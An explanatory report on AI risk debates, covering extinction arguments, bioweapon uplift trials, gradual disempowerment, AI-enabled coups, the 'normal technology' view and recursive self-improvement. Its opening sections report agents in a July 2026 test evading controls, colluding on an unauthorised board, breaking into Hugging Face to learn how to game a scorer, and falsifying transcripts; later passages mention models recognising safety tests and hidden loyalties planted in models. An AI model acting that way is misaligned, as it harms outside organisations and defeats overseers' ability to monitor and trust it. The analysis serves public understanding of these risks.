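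In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems first, then into Hugging Face's. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026).

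Three outside researchers then studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

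Many of the agents on the board had been given tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and they looked for other ways to pass. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, said that they broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others.

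The agents also tried to hide the cheating. They wrongly expected the scorer to read their records, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, described these as tests that were easy to notice and said the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This is strong evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. It also gives some support to the claim about resources, because the agents sought access and credentials as a means to another goal. The investigators reported no sign that the agents had any goal beyond passing a test, but that is only partly reassuring because the takeover argument doesn't require a sinister goal. However, the test measured the agents' skill at breaking into computers, and OpenAI had lowered the safeguards,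 so these agents were more likely than most to attack something.

The conclusions about motive also have limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the large amount of material, and METR says those agents are often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer, as Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

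Other AI companies were affected too. The Tribune reported that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, apparently unnoticed, and that Google's Gemini was reportedly involved in an incident in September. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. In all of these cases, people could still study what had gone wrong, change the models and try again, although at OpenAI nobody was watching closely enough to stop the attack as it happened.

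### Can anyone test the extinction argument?

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had argued that AI might make the economy grow ten times faster, later founded the company Mechanize with Matthew Barnett to help automate work. In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025), the three founders complained that nobody could refute Yudkowsky and Soares until a superintelligence existed. They reject the premise about training because they see the helpful behaviour of present models as evidence that developers can shape a system's values. They think Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this evidence too easily. The founders' business depends on automation going ahead, which gives them a financial interest in the debate but doesn't make their argument wrong.

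Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar criticism, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't become religious arguments. Abbass called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific", according to Prothom Alo.

Researchers can't safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they can test several premises of that argument on weaker systems, and the results could support or undermine those premises. For example, they can check whether models resist shutdown when it conflicts with a task, or behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of another model so that it no longer treated the situation as a test, it behaved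 worse.

The objection is much stronger against anyone who counts every misbehaving model as evidence of doom and every well-behaved one as evidence of nothing. Probability theory doesn't allow this. If *H* is the hypothesis that training fails to set goals reliably and *E* is an observation of misbehaviour, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) · P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) · P(not *E*).

The probability someone gives *H* before looking is therefore an average of the two probabilities they might hold afterwards. If seeing misbehaviour would raise it, not seeing any must lower it. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The rise and the fall need not be the same size. A system clever enough to fake good behaviour would behave well under test whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is weak evidence. Good behaviour from a model too simple to deceive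 anyone is stronger evidence, but it is evidence about simple models. Years of mostly helpful chatbots should make people somewhat less worried about training, and the incidents of July 2026 should make them more worried again.

### Biological weapons and other misuse

The misuse that researchers worry about most is someone using AI to start a pandemic. That person would get expert help from a model despite its safeguards, obtain the materials, and make and release a contagious pathogen that spreads faster than governments can respond. Prothom Alo reported that Russell thinks misuse, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI, is a greater danger over the next year or two than systems escaping control.

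Amodei argues that the world has been safer than it might have been because the same person has rarely had both the ability and the wish to cause mass death. Someone able to make a pathogen usually has years of training, a good career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins appears to have carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001. But neither used an agent that spreads from person to person. Amodei fears that an AI tutor could give an angry amateur the skills of a virologist.

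Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that such people may not want to use a biological weapon even if they could. The work would take months, the attacker might fall ill, and a disease doesn't single out the people the attacker hates. He replies that some terrorists are very patient and that an attack only has to happen once. Other barriers exist, but some are weak. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus.

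Researchers have tested whether AI really gives amateurs such skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence and included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

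AI did not help more people complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

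The main result is less informative than it looks because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps.

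Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The pooled estimate is consistent with doubling but makes tripling look unlikely, although Anthropic may have measured something different. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of that period could not turn most beginners into virologists within two months.

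The trial is much weaker evidence about late 2026. The models have improved a great deal since then, and people are more used to working with them. Someone with scientific training, who can tell when an answer is wrong, might also gain more than a beginner. But the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a laboratory and supplies ready and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Repeating it with current models and more participants would be one of the most useful experiments on AI risk.

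Even a successful attack might leave most people alive. Amodei speaks of casualties potentially in the millions or more. His extreme case is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Possibly nothing on Earth could digest them, so they could spread without limit. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time.

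### A gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control of their future without an attack or a disobedient AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, any firm or country that insisted on using people would fall behind its competitors. Governments that could collect most of their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. People would also find it harder to reverse the change, because the institutions they would need to do so would depend on AI too.

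David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks this is already beginning. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war, and that society is "handing over more and more power to it".

The economic part of the argument depends on AI replacing human labour in general. Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Amodei expects that to be harder this time, because AI may also be better at whatever new jobs appear. Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive than a person, the cost of dealing with people could exceed the value of their work, and that even if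 it didn't, their wages might be very low. In January 2026 he acknowledged that AI was probably not yet displacing workers.

People can lose their work without losing political power, though. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of influence in most democracies, because they vote and own property. A society that shared the income from AI widely and kept its elections could remain under human control even if hardly anyone had a job. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property rights last only while courts, police and armies uphold them, and that those institutions have never had to do so for a population they didn't need. Oil states are a partial comparison. Some governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. History therefore gives us reason to worry about gradual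 disempowerment but not to think it inevitable, though strong institutions would have to be in place before the income from AI arrived.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. The coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Amodei thinks AI could remove this check on dictators, and his main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Fully autonomous weapons would not refuse orders. AI surveillance could read every message in a country and detect dissent before it spread, and personalised propaganda could shape opinion over years. An AI strategist better than any human could plan how to use all three.

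Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how such a group might succeed in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The head of a government or company could use personally loyal AI systems to replace officials or soldiers who might object. Someone who helps develop a model could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after the armed forces adopted it. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable models could use them to plan and carry out a coup before anyone else had comparable help. All of these methods work best if the AI does exactly what the plotters want, so better alignment could increase this danger.

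Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat here, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies, including by implication his own. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter an attempt to conquer other countries, because a sufficiently advanced AI might find a way to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A government could also use surveillance and propaganda to control its own people without giving another country a clear reason to retaliate. These abilities are speculative, and no AI has come close to showing most of them. The point about soldiers and officials is less speculative, since it requires only machines that can do their jobs.

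Amodei's interests complicate his advice. He wants democracies to use powerful AI against their autocratic rivals, and Anthropic sells AI to the American military under a contract worth up to $200 million, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported. The same article noted that LeCun had accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain regulations that would hurt open AI models. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) recommended taking Amodei's views seriously but with some scepticism because of his financial stake.

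Even if his motives are pure, safety measures can still conflict. Keeping the most capable models within a few companies would make it harder for a terrorist to use one, but would give those companies, and any government that could command them, an advantage that nobody else could check. Publishing the models would spread that power more widely, but would also let anyone remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a pathogen.

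## Why do some researchers reject both pictures?

Accelerationists and pessimists mostly agree that AI will soon surpass people by a wide margin and transform the world shortly afterwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, that it will spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did, and that governments should treat it accordingly.

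Some computer scientists reject both pictures because they doubt that today's kind of AI can reach human-level intelligence. Some critics reject them because they think attention is going to a hypothetical future when it should go to present harms.

### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and adoption, which people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption begins when people and firms use the products, and it leads to wider change only as they reorganise their work around them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave the example of a language model (invention), a code editor built on it (innovation) and individuals using the editor to make simple apps (early adoption).

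Invention can be very fast, but the outside world limits the speed of the other stages. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a simulated game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because companies had to make the existing cars safe enough before putting many more on the road. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also in people's heads, so an AI system may have to learn the work separately at each organisation.

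Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They doubt the common claim that AI is spreading unusually fast, although 40% of American adults had tried generative AI within two years of the first popular product, compared with 20% who had adopted personal computers within three years. A chatbot costs far less than a computer did, and the 40% figure counts someone who asks it one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day.

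The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. Firms had to rebuild factories to use electric motors properly, but they can use a new AI model over the internet the day it is released, and the model can help with the reorganisation. New firms can also organise around AI from the start. The argument for a long delay is more convincing for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and the law prescribes much of the procedure, than for a small software company.

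So far the economy looks roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal and agreed with them about jobs, citing ordinary GDP growth, American unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for their first job. The evidence also does little to show which side is right, because many who expect an intelligence explosion would also expect ordinary growth until shortly before it.

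### Control without outsmarting the machine

The takeover argument is that the more intelligent side gains control, so people will lose it once AI is clever enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think control depends instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, not better brains. The right comparison is therefore between AI and people who use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

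These researchers think few important tasks are like chess, where a grandmaster who overrules a program usually makes the move worse. In many areas, they argue, chance limits everyone's performance, and skilled people are already close to the limit. They offer two predictions that could prove them wrong: AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

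Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still held in October 2025, when the best human forecasters outperformed every model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. The trend pointed to a tie in late 2026, which would still be consistent with the prediction. Their persuasion prediction looks weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity willingly. These results don't contradict their exact prediction, but they make it harder to believe that skilled human persuaders are near the limit.

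If AI won't greatly outperform people who have AI of their own, those people can control it in ordinary ways. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that fall between having a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation, and trusting the model's values. These include audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit, and "least privilege", the cybersecurity rule of giving each program only the access it needs. For example, a firm that lets an AI agent draft payments but not send them doesn't have to be smarter than the agent to control it. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

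They also think a system that took instructions dangerously literally would fail long before anyone gave it much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might run red lights or steal the paperclips, and its owner would switch it off and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, because research could still show that the true risk is zero.

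The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI's agents got out through gaps in ordinary security while nobody was watching, and better monitoring might have stopped them. But the attack also counts against two of the essay's assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, whereas these agents attacked an outside company during an internal test. They had also expected market forces to keep developers careful, as when the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo after losing its licence. Commercial pressure did not make OpenAI watch its experiment closely enough. Their answer to deception also has a weakness, because a system can pass the early tests by recognising them as tests, which some models already do.

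They leave out military AI because it involves classified systems and unusual pressures. That is a large omission, since armies at war may have the strongest reasons to hand power to AI quickly.

### Resilience or restriction

Some people who fear superintelligence want only a few closely supervised developers to build the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the policy that limits who can have nuclear weapons, and think it would fail. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

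One reason is that a model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request. A shop and a fraudster could ask for the same persuasive email. Mail filters and browser warnings can still stop the fraud, whatever program wrote the message. Similarly, companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would also help against an attacker who never used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the case against restriction in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to Thompson, who thought AI might be too dangerous for ordinary policy. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but researchers everywhere know the main techniques for building AI, and open-weight models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to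 keep adding restrictions, perhaps licensing every release or banning open-weight models, and a cheaper way of training models could still make those restrictions ineffective.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a practical weakness. It requires many agencies, firms and local bodies to act, and the American government has done little of the work. DNA screening, for example, is a sensible defence that hardly exists in some places, as the MIT study Amodei cited showed. A pandemic could also do enormous damage before society recovered. A few months' delay would therefore be worthwhile if defenders used it well. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this, saying that restricted access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time.

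The harder conflict is over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they keep a few companies from holding all the power, but admit that releasing model weights could also release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one were possible. They call this tension "inescapable". Because they don't trust anyone's probabilities of catastrophe, they recommend policies that would help in either future, such as requiring developers to be more open about risks, monitoring how people use AI and better protecting hospitals and power grids from attack.

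### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

The changes Narayanan and Kapoor made to their argument up to mid-2026 were mostly in emphasis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that they should have made it clearer that "normal" did not mean predictable, since even specialists had failed to foresee some of the harm chatbots did to vulnerable users. They wrote that they should also have been clearer about the need for resilience against widespread everyday harms as well as possible catastrophes. They also said that their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the software.

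In the May 2026 reply, they treated the danger separately from the economic forecast. An attacker can use a new model at once, even though a company may need years to reorganise itself around AI. They now gave readers little reason to think that slow adoption would protect them, and wrote that the transition would not be smooth by default.

In Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter the same month, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. Even so, they counted the project as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

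On 14 September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest statement on safety since the original essay. They describe the events at OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-of-control incidents, and present their view as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and an AI safety community that mostly sees a crisis of alignment. The 13,000-word essay is a change of emphasis for them, since they had called catastrophic loss of control speculative. Their theory remains the same, because it is compatible with incidents that engineers contain.

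The disagreement has influenced how companies talk about policy. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described two schools of thought. If AI is a normal technology, society will have time to adapt and conventional policy should work. If superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen, ordinary regulation probably won't be enough, and AI companies will have to work closely with several governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI recommended building resilience in both cases.

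OpenAI applied the normal view to AI at about the level of late 2025, and concluded that most of it should face few new rules and certainly not fifty sets of state laws. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, support safety regulation sector by sector, and they mean their argument to cover AI far more advanced than today's. OpenAI was closer to them on daily life, which it expected to stay "surprisingly constant" because habits change slowly.

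### The technical sceptics and their record

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt the technology more directly. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the world works so that it can predict the results of its actions. He doesn't think learning to predict text will produce a good enough model. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Marcus thinks neural networks need to work with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. That September he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

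Some of their earlier claims now look wrong. In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could explain this correctly. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on a wide range of tests.

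LeCun also offered a mathematical argument in 2023. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. Suppose each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and the model can never recover. An answer of *n* pieces is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each piece of an answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. The formula behind these figures is correct if errors are permanent, but that assumption was wrong for reasoning. Models can notice a mistake and go back, so they now often reach the right answer through very long chains of reasoning.

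Scores have also risen quickly on tests designed to expose the weaknesses of language models. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, appeared in March 2025, when the best AI systems scored below 10%. Eleven months later, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules the player must discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, and that September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

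Scores also rose sharply on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI. The pace surprised experts as well as sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

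Marcus can still claim some credit. Lean, which checked the recent mathematical proofs, is the kind of symbolic program he wanted neural networks to work with, and the gap between Astra's two scores suggests that the software around a model matters a great deal. In 2022 he listed five things and predicted that AI would not be able to do all of them by 2029. AI now looks close to doing one of them, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, but not to another, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

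Doubts about AI's reliability have held up better than doubts about its ability. LeCun's formula still applies to work where mistakes can't be undone, such as sending money or deleting records. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 such steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Test scores are a poor measure of this reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam but could not practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge more than the judgement lawyers need. AI's success on the harder tests is strong evidence against the claim that it couldn't solve such problems, but only weak evidence against the forecast of slow adoption.

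Some people accept that AI is progressing rapidly but still dismiss the danger. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" and compared it to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is weak because people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building advanced AI.

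### Critics who put present harms first

Gebru's concern about AI comes from harms she has measured. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Errors like these can do damage even without superintelligence, once police or employers rely on similar software.

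In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the wish to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics through a group of overlapping movements that hope to use technology to improve or transcend humanity. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' contempt for marginalised people survives in some of these movements. They place accelerationists and those who warn of extinction in the same tradition because both treat AGI as the central event of the future.

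The thesis is useful as history, since many founders and funders of AI companies did come from these circles, but it is much weaker as an argument about risk. Defenders of alignment research object that the acronym lumps together people who disagree with one another, and the origins of an idea don't settle whether it is true. Bengio and Hinton also reached their worries through decades of work on neural networks. Gebru and Torres make a separate engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything for everyone, whereas engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. They would rather see AI built for defined tasks. Yudkowsky, whom they criticise, would agree that nobody knows how to make a general system safe.

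AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists reason about them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued for the group that talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as inevitable, when governments and citizens could decide whether anyone builds it. They also accused longtermists of hiding guesses behind mathematics. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would "save" ten million lives on average, more than almost any policy for people alive today. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, yet the result looks precise. Loi and colleagues add that such calculations appear neutral but leave out dignity and rights, which are hard to express in numbers.

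This is a good objection to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. It has less force against Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Even a 1% chance of extinction would mean an average of about 80 million deaths among people alive now, without counting future generations. One can doubt his figure, but someone who accepted it would have reason to be alarmed without accepting longtermism.

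*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) examines the quarrel between the AI ethics and alignment communities. Researchers in AI ethics accuse the alignment side of speculation, elitism and drawing away money and attention. Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss catastrophe without a sound argument, and that fixing biased algorithms may matter little if catastrophe is coming. Bristow and colleagues think much of the hostility comes from a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. The two communities also tend to have different values. Alignment researchers more often try to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics researchers give priority to those already worst off.

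Bristow and colleagues warn that both pictures are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. Watters (2026), a longtime critic of technology in schools, is one example. She shares Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of talk about superintelligence, but in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* she rejects their label too.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics made the complaint again after Coxon resigned. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI that month, as they had about once a year since the 2023 letter. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender objected to how news outlets chose whom to treat as experts. The article argued that reporters listen closely to people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, but ignore outside critics or treat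 them as token sceptics.

The best direct evidence suggests that people can worry about an AI catastrophe and AI's present harms at the same time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, which remained the greater concern.

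Survey participants saw only a few headlines, far less than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's post, and the experiments could not measure how officials spend their time or donors their money. Erich Grunewald examined some of that evidence, including new policies, internet searches and funding, in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). He found no clear sign that work on present harms had suffered as talk of extinction grew, though he couldn't observe what would have happened without that talk.

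Bristow and colleagues found that the two communities also support many of the same policies, and that both worry about competition that rewards haste and don't trust companies to regulate themselves. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents, for example, would help people studying discrimination as well as those studying loss of control.

A real conflict is most plausible over money. Loi and colleagues reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. But the foundation funded that work because it feared a catastrophe. Without that fear, much of the money might have gone to malaria nets or animal welfare rather than research on biased software. Public research budgets and regulators' staff are easier to divert, since a government has to divide them between the two concerns.

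## Could AI that builds better AI outrun human oversight?

Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect come from outside the computer, and AI research has fewer of them. A researcher can write code, run an experiment on the company's own machines and read the result without recruiting patients or rebuilding a factory. The company can also use a new model to help build the next one before anyone outside the company has seen it. If AI dramatically speeds up one field, it will probably be AI research.

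Recursive self-improvement sharply divides the camps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring great benefits and grave dangers in the same short period. Both Amodei's compressed century and the system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would come sooner. Those who expect obstacles to self-improvement think society will have far longer to prepare for either.

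### A model of the feedback loop

More capable AI can do more of the research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability multiplies the research that people and AI together get done in a month by 2^*a*, and the research needed for the next doubling by 2^*b*. Each doubling then takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before.

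With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, a doubling raises research effort by about 41% but difficulty by about 74%, so the next one takes about 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 15. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 10 months.

| Doubling | Months it takes if *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 | Total months so far | Months it takes if *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 | Total months so far |
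|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 27 | 9.7 | 22 |
| 5th | 27.6 | 95 | 5.2 | 41 |
| 10th | 78 | 363 | 1.8 | 56 |

AI contributes to its own improvement in both cases, but only in the second does its contribution grow faster than the difficulty. Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as capable. They take 30 years in the first case and less than five in the second. The doubling times in the second case shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them has a finite total:

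12 / (1 − 2^(−0.3)) ≈ 64 months.

Taken literally, the formula implies that AI would become infinitely capable in the sixth year, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth of this kind is impossible unless the time needed to go once around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Developers need time to train and test a model, so the real process would depart from the formula at some point. But that may not help human oversight much. If no doubling could take less than three months, the faster case would reach a steady four doublings a year from the eighth doubling onwards, and AI would still become 16 times as capable every year.

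### Computing power, experiments and money

The model assumes that research depends only on effort, but automated researchers would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power. It could in one version of their analysis, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, the shortage held research back regardless of effort. The two versions imply opposite answers about whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion, and the data don't show which is right.

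The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. The comparison with mathematics works better for some parts of AI research than for others. The economist Tom Cunningham explains in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) that an agent can cheaply try thousands of ways to word a prompt or improve the software around a model. A change to pretraining is much harder to judge, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at that scale is slow and expensive.

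*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds several such limits to models like the one above. Progress could also stall for lack of good data, or because AI can do most of the work but lacks the "taste" to choose promising questions. Money could ease some of these limits, since more capable AI may bring in more revenue to spend on chips. However, data centres and power stations take years to build, and investors may not want to pay for them indefinitely. Better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips might run more experiments.

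### How much of the research AI already does

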